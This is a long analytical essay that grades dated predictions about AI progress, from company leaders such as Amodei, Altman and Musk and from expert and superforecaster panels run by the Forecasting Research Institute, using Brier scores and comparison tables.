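Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because the people who made the promises ran the companies that had to keep them. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists several such promises. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive for 2017, then hands-free driving and a million robotaxis for 2020. John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be autonomous by 2021 and that private car ownership would be nearly over by 2025. None of this happened on time. Musk also promised an unsupervised robotaxi service in Austin, but it launched with safety drivers.

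Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Optimistic forecasters were roughly right about when the technology would first work somewhere, but years too early about when it would work nearly everywhere. Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way when the head of an AI company sees a model do a job once and expects every company to be using it within months.

Keenable counts 44 missed predictions by 30 people, six of them by Musk, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. The list contains only misses, so it can't give a success rate. It was also unlikely to include pessimists, because someone who predicts a milestone by 2030 is correct if it arrives in 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes, and counts one among five settled forecasts, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical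 Olympiad. But five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions.

In the best-known study of such predictions as a group, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions in 2012 of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala could not tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts', or either from the predictions that had already failed.

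This is a good reason to ignore a professor who expects human-level AI in twenty years, but a weaker reason to ignore a chief executive who says what AI will do by September. People get better at forecasting when they find out quickly whether they were right. Someone who makes twenty-year predictions finds out perhaps twice in a career, and so gets much less practice than someone who makes six-month predictions about a product they are building.

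Dated predictions also invite the planning fallacy, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 term for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56. Their average forecast for the case where everything went as badly as possible was only 49 days.

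The usual explanation is that planners imagine the steps of their own plan, each of which looks manageable, and neglect the many ways the plan can go wrong. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The standard remedy is to base the estimate on how long similar projects took. Buehler's group also found that people tended to overestimate how long someone else would take, which may be relevant to outsiders' forecasts about AI.

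### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code". Almost nothing could refute a claim that something "may" happen, but people often repeat this one as a firm prediction.

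Amodei did not specify whose code the 90% referred to. The forecast failed badly for the software industry as a whole. More than six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough source, but the gap between 25% and 90% is too big for errors in the estimate to change the conclusion.

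A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this covered all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that the company-wide average was about 50% of merged lines (those accepted into a shared codebase) and that only a minority of teams were near 90%. This estimate draws on public statements and private conversations with staff, and nobody outside the company had a count. Including scripts that are run once and discarded would bring the share closer to 90%.

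The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had written no code by hand for over two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the first company-wide figure with a clear definition. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

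| When | Whose code | Share written by AI | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Whole industry, production code | 20–25% | Claude, asked by The Information |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, merged lines | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny's own | 100% | Cherny, reported by Nolan |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, merged code | more than 80% | Anthropic |

Even at Anthropic, Amodei's three-to-six-month forecast took about fourteen months to come nearly true. Redwood Research reads his range as roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Redwood's own estimate in October, 9 to 15 months, was much closer. Still, Amodei's March 2025 forecast was less wrong about Anthropic's code than the assumption that AI's share would stay in the single digits.

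The forecast also used a poor measure. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, so the share of code written by AI can rise much faster than useful output. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI did write 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive as without it.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most important forecast has not yet been resolved. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science and technology office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Amodei, who describes such AI more fully as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", adds that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly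 this view.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn the description into something that can fail. On its reading, powerful AI could do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now
- do virtually all the remote research work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

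If AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. The first is the easiest to check, at least for people inside the companies.

Anthropic gave no probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in other statements Amodei said only that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. Redwood Research assumes Anthropic's probability is 50% and puts its own at 6%. On that assumption, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Redwood Research's will be 0.88 if it does and 0.004 if it doesn't.

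To avoid having to wait until July 2027 to judge Anthropic's prediction, Redwood Research also worked out what would have to happen earlier for it to be right. It compressed the AI 2027 scenario into 60% of the time. On that timeline, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times as fast in June and about 5 times as fast in September. AI would fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and all of AI research by February 2027, a month before powerful AI.

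Progress in 2026 was faster than Redwood Research expected but apparently slower than Anthropic's forecast required. Redwood Research gave the forecast a 6% chance mainly because of METR's trend, which pointed to a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success, and 3 hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) dates the 3-hour mark to April. Both came about eight months early. But in November METR's evaluators found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). That is a large increase, but a company about to fully automate its research engineering should be moving faster. The forecast will therefore probably fail, though its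 odds look better than when Redwood Research gave it 6%.

Amodei's own wording has moved as well. In June 2026 Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The middle of that range is about eleven months later than the middle of the 2025 one, although only fifteen months had passed. (In January 2025 Amodei had also called powerful AI "quite likely" within two to three years. Measured from that statement, the slip is only about five months.)

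Deliberate delays now make these predictions harder to score. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed its next model. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait may grow. If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, it would lose at most two weeks in thirteen, since research could continue with the older model, and two weeks can't explain a prediction that misses by a year. But if the wait grows to several months, Anthropic could reasonably say that it had forecast what was possible and then chosen to go slower.

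### OpenAI's agents and research goals

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, though a strict scorer couldn't count it as either a hit or a miss, because Altman said only that it "may" happen. Calling it a miss is fair for most offices but harsh for software, since by January 2026 some leading engineers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had handed all of their coding to AI. In other work agents were a disappointment. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that people in the industry had hoped training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also make them good at messier work, but during 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening.

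OpenAI has also been too cautious, by more than a year in the case of mathematics. In a 2025 statement collected by the blogger jessicata, who grades a sample of AI predictions every year, the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". But in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

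Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a better forecast. In 2025 he thought it likely that AI "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed one of Schmidt's forecasts about AI mathematics as "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who anticipated the mathematics results.

OpenAI's best-known dates are goals rather than forecasts. In October 2025 Altman said the company was aiming for an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail. A company can sensibly set a goal it has only a 20% chance of meeting, if trying is worthwhile, so missing the goal wouldn't show that its forecast was wrong. Companies also rarely aim for a date later than the one they expect, so a goal is best read as the early end of what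 the company thinks possible.

The deadline for OpenAI's September 2026 goal has passed, and whether the company met it depends on what an intern does. If an intern carries out experiments that someone else has specified, AI could do much of that work by spring 2026, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But human interns also learn which questions are worth asking, and Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. OpenAI's March 2028 goal requires that ability too, so meeting the first goal is weak evidence that the company will meet the second.

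### Musk, Hassabis and Legg on AGI

Musk, who also runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". jessicata grades this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The deadline for that prediction is December 31, 2026. By then AI will have beaten the best mathematicians at a lot of mathematics, but "anything" is a very demanding standard, and METR's staff had found no use for the evaluations that models designed in the autumn. In his self-driving forecasts, Musk likewise replaced each missed deadline with another about a year away.

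Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used a more careful test of AGI, that it should be able to invent scientific ideas as well as prove existing ones. His examples are coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis, or with relativity from the information Einstein had. In autumn 2024 he said this could happen in "as soon as 10 years", but in 2025 he thought it was "probably like 3-5 years away". The proofs of 2026 don't meet Hassabis's test because people had posed the problems.

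In 2025 Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He was giving about the same date in 2011, when DeepMind was a year-old start-up, and such consistency is rare in this field.

Most of the important statements have not yet come due.

| Who | Statement | Made | Runs until | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Superintelligence "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Forecast |
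| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Forecast |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Forecast |
| Amodei | Powerful AI "quite likely" in 2–3 years | January 2025 | January 2028 | Forecast |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Goal |
| Legg | 50% chance of AGI in three years | 2025 | 2028 | Forecast with a probability |
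| Altman | AGI "probably" during this president's term | January 2025 | January 2029 | Forecast |
| Hassabis | AI that invents major scientific ideas | 2025 | 2028–2030 | Forecast |

### How late the leaders tend to be

The broadest comparison between leaders and everyone else is from Todd, who looked back in October 2026 over 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

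Todd's comparison is informal and could be biased because it includes Todd's own forecasts, though Todd judges those fairly harshly. Of the predictions in an article Todd published in March 2025, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. On a forecasting panel Todd joined in August 2025, three outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges, and two forecasts were much too slow.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors, and other outsiders may have made the same mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so if progress keeps its pace, a score of 10% would next rise to 20% rather than 12%.

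The short period is a bigger problem than the self-scoring. Progress was fast throughout, so anyone who expected fast progress would have looked accurate, whatever their reasons. Eighteen months of self-driving forecasts from 2016 would have produced a very different rule. Musk promised a coast-to-coast self-driving trip within about a year, and it had not happened three years later.

The rule also comes from short forecasts, and it could be extended to long ones in two ways. Six months turning into 18 could mean that events happen up to a year later than leaders predict, or that they take up to three times as long. The two readings give the same result for a six-month forecast but diverge quickly for longer ones.

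| Statement | Months from statement to deadline | Latest date if leaders run up to a year late | Latest date if things take up to three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, powerful AI by March 2027 | 24 | March 2028 | March 2031 |
| OpenAI, automated researcher by March 2028 | 29 | March 2029 | January 2033 |
| Altman, AGI by January 2029 | 48 | January 2030 | January 2037 |

Which version is right depends on why leaders are late. If they know the rate of progress but forget that companies take time to put a new model to work, the delay should be roughly constant. If they overestimate the rate itself, the delay grows with how far ahead they are forecasting. The forecast about code looks more like the first kind of error, since much of the delay was in getting Anthropic's teams to use the tools. The arrival of powerful AI depends more on the rate of progress, so it would be rash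 to use Todd's rule to conclude that it will come by early 2028.

### Whether interested forecasts are worth anything

The case for discounting leaders doesn't depend on their past errors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that they want to promote their own work and raise money, and that people who run AI companies were bullish about AI to begin with. It also credits them with the best view of the next generation of models, and with having been among the most accurate about recent progress, if too optimistic. Its conclusion is that progress will probably be slower than they expect, but maybe only by a few years. (80,000 Hours, a careers charity, also published Todd's 2025 article, so this isn't fully independent support for Todd's ranking.)

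A forecast can help a company raise money even if it is wrong. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within three years if it really is that close, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought AGI was 20% likely to arrive in that time should raise that estimate only to 27% after hearing the prediction. If the executive had only a 10% chance of making the prediction when AGI wasn't that close, the estimate should rise to 69%. Outsiders can't observe these probabilities, but investors visibly reward talk of fast progress, so 60% is probably closer to the truth than 10%.

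Agreement among AI company leaders is weaker evidence because the leaders are self-selected. Five independent executives of the first kind would raise the listener's probability from 20% to about 65%. But people who thought AGI was fifty years away mostly didn't start companies to build it, so those who did would tend to agree with each other whatever the truth was. Legg chose his date before there was much money in AI, so a fundraising motive can't easily explain it, but someone with a later date would have been less likely to help found DeepMind.

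Selection is worse at explaining why the same people change their minds. It applied equally to Hassabis in autumn 2024 and January 2025, but his forecast moved from as soon as ten years to three to five years. Altman and Amodei grew more confident over the same winter, just after OpenAI's reasoning models had made large gains. Their new confidence was partly justified because the faster trend lasted, but some of it rested on the hope that reasoning would carry over to messy work.

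Leaders also have a recruitment motive, since both warnings and boasts can attract candidates. In November Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because it was known for responsible practices. This weakens a common defence of leaders' forecasts, that nobody would exaggerate a danger that invites regulation. The defence still has some merit. Amodei's essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI can improve itself, and set the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. A company that only wanted to sell chatbots would hardly ask for that. But critics can answer that strict rules also burden smaller rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of both hype and regulatory capture. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)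 reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay. One day's share price is weak evidence about motives, but it does show that investors don't always react badly to warnings.

Vague wording may be a bigger problem than any motive, because it lets forecasters avoid being proved wrong. Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (September 2026) quotes a warning that AI capabilities would be "quite scary" in six months to a year, a prediction nobody could score. Even Anthropic's relatively detailed forecast can be read in two ways. One of jessicata's readers argues that it covers only work that takes Nobel Prize winners hours, days or perhaps weeks, and not the discoveries that take them years.

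Redwood Research was more bothered by Amodei later calling the 90% forecast true than by the forecast being wrong. It concluded that Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust, even about something as simple as how much of Anthropic's code AI writes. It thought precise claims in the company's system cards deserve a good deal of trust because more people check them. It also asked AI companies for more forecasts covering the next 3 to 12 months, with clear tests.

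People with a stake in AI can make dated predictions too, and their stake doesn't affect how those predictions are scored. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was above eight hours but too uncertain to confirm the prediction. Before the deadline, Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

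## Two forecasting panels: subject experts against superforecasters

Company leaders choose which predictions to make and how vaguely to word them. Members of a forecasting panel all answer the same questions under the same rules, so it is much easier to tell who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two panels that compare subject experts with superforecasters. Few of the experts on either panel work for frontier AI companies, so neither panel tests insiders directly, but both give some evidence on whether knowing the field helps people foresee fast progress.

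### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

The first panel, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The institute has published these two numbers both ways round, but 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament, which fits this version better.)

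Only some of the experts worked on AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that others studied nuclear war or biological risks, and that most had published in their field or had a strong record in industry (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Each participant first made forecasts alone, then revised them in a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers put experts and superforecasters on the same teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about human extinction, and each person also received 45 randomly chosen shorter-range questions.

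It is hard to reward people for forecasting extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the prize if it happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money therefore rewarded other things, such as persuading other participants or correctly predicting smaller disasters that might come first. Participants could also earn money through reciprocal scoring, which meant guessing what other people would guess. This gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes, though it may also reward them for staying close to conventional opinion. The shorter-range questions about AI didn't have this problem, because the institute could wait for the answers.

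By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They included questions on three AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. Another question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

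| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. All four results reflect the same burst of progress in language models, so they are not independent evidence in the experts' favour. If they amount to one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. If they were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios in the table.

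The experts still didn't do well. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

### Why the overall scores came out level

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

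One reason is that the four outcomes in the table were a small part of the total. Other questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters' scores differ little on such questions. If one group gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 5%, and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0025, and both look excellent.

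The experts also did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

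Experts in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did. AI progressed even faster than its experts expected, while these two climate technologies progressed more slowly than either group expected. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed, or specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred. Two fields aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The second is a reason for caution about relying on AI company staff, who are more committed to their technology than most academics are to theirs.

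Other evidence suggests that knowledge of the field did help. Between 2021 and 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in forecasting benchmark scores, and experts and superforecasters both began by badly underestimating progress on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Enthusiasm and luck alone would give experts no particular reason to improve faster.

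Both groups in the tournament clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not trend extrapolation.

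The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result may not hold for AI alone. It is still a useful warning that forecasters need a good reason to depart from a trend, and the belief that the trend can't continue has been a poor reason for AI benchmarks.

The institute had hoped to find out whether people who forecast well over two or three years also share a particular view of the distant future. So far, the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks have all been close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument barely moved either side. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people argue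 more freely for what they already believe when no result that could embarrass them is due soon.

A smaller follow-up study had a similar result. Its 22 participants included some who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and others who put it at about 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the answer to the best single question resolving by 2030 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. So a good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but only a weak reason to trust their view of what AI will eventually do.

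The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Who sits on the newer panel

The second panel has many more AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that began in June 2025 and sends its members about six questions a month for at least three years. Its first three surveys drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

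The experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. The answers are thoughtful by the standards of opinion surveys, but the median expert spent only about seven minutes on each question.

Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Company staff were also less willing than others to take part. The ten organisations that had trained the largest models employed 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving those respondents more weight, which raised their share to 16%. But weighting can't show how the people who declined would have answered, and people working on the most secret projects may have been the least likely to accept.

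The panel's forecasts showed no systematic difference between its four kinds of expert. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This seems to contradict the idea that people in the industry expect faster progress, but the comparison could easily miss a difference at the five frontier companies, which employed only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members. If all 20 had given higher forecasts than everyone else on the panel, the median industry forecast would have been at about the 68th percentile of the other 56 industry members' forecasts. The median for all 339 experts would have been at only about the 53rd percentile of the other 319 experts' forecasts.

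LEAP is therefore good evidence of what well-informed outsiders believe. It also shows that working somewhere in the AI industry doesn't by itself make someone's forecasts very different, but it can't show whether people inside Anthropic or OpenAI forecast better than others.

### Forecasts that came due early

Many of LEAP's questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, but AI has already passed several of the panel's median forecasts. The fullest comparison comes from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and checked some of its forecasts in October 2026.

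| Question | Whose median | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2026 | Experts | 14% | At least 33%, around the start of the year |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Work assisted by AI at end of 2025 | Most of the panel | About 4% | 5.7% |
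| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | Roughly $115 billion in the autumn |

FrontierMath problems might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on the benchmark by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI passed 90% about four years before the 2030 deadline. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel but forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, a score AI had beaten by the end of 2025. The median expert also gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution about a year after that forecast.

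The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made of hard programming problems, was even quicker. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the survey closed on December 20, 2025, with experts expecting a top score of 33% at the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. (Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems, since the benchmark keeps changing them.)

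One reader objected that the jump was less dramatic than it looks. The hard set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so AI models had already solved 20% of the set between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The objection is fair about the size of the jump, and with so few problems, luck also affects the score. But a model with a true 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more of the 15 only about 5% of the time. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, so a good forecaster should have allowed for a lucky run.

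The time horizon forecasts are the most revealing because they show which trend people had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When it began, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

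Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes log2(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings, and about 8.4 months of the year remained. The experts' forecast therefore implies a doubling time of about 7 months. This is almost exactly METR's average for 2019 to 2025, and much slower than the 131 days METR had measured for models since 2023. METR measured those trends at 50% success, but if the 80% horizon grew at the same rates, the forecasts would have been:

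| Doubling time assumed | 80% horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (average since 2019) | 3.4 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

Todd forecast 6 hours, close to the middle row, and in October judged this to be on track. The panel's median might reflect panellists who knew the seven-month figure but hadn't followed the updates, or a deliberate judgment that the faster trend wouldn't last. Either way, private information had little to do with it, because METR had published the faster rates in January and Anthropic had published its own test results for Claude Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened. METR's measurement of that model, 3 hours and 6 minutes, came out on May 8, while some panellists were still answering.

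Experts' longer-range answers imply a much sharper slowdown. Their median date for a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success was 2030. Rising to that from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would take 1.23 doublings over at least three years, or about two and a half years per doubling. Group medians may not be consistent with each other, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. Still, few people who expected the trend to continue even at its old rate would have given a date after 2027.

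Superforecasters gave 2028 for the same milestone, and the public gave 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on every AI benchmark. They still expected slightly slower progress in LEAP's first three surveys, with predictions below the experts' on 26% of comparable forecasts and above them on only 4%.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds faster since. In both 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecast barely changed. This is some evidence that superforecasters can learn about AI, though their forecasts also started lower than the experts'.

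### Money and adoption

The panel's forecasts about AI's use in the economy were closer, although still mostly too low. AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most panellists expected. But they made that forecast after LEAP had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version gives a range whose midpoint is 4.1% for November 2024.

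The panellists had therefore predicted a doubling. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share of work had grown by a factor of only 1.4, so they overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level. Whether that counts as too pessimistic depends on which of the two matters more to the reader. Growth matters more for predicting when AI will be everywhere.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. In October, Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than a widely quoted figure of $70 billion, which had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Adding the remaining $50 billion or so to Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September gives $115 billion. Anthropic's total might be lower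 if it counted partner sales differently, but it would have to fall by almost 40% to bring the sum down to $90 billion. The superforecasters therefore almost certainly guessed too low, though by less than the $70 billion figure for OpenAI suggested.

Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high, though the actual figure may still fall within the range Todd gave. Raising every forecast after the benchmark results would have led to the same mistake.

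### A percentage that was not a probability

LEAP's most quoted result came from a question that offered three scenarios for overall AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. The first version of the paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, and contrasted the 23% with the much bolder claims of company leaders.

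But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that this is like forecasting a candidate's share of the vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

For example, one panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The average answer is compatible with almost any belief between these two, and with some outside that range.

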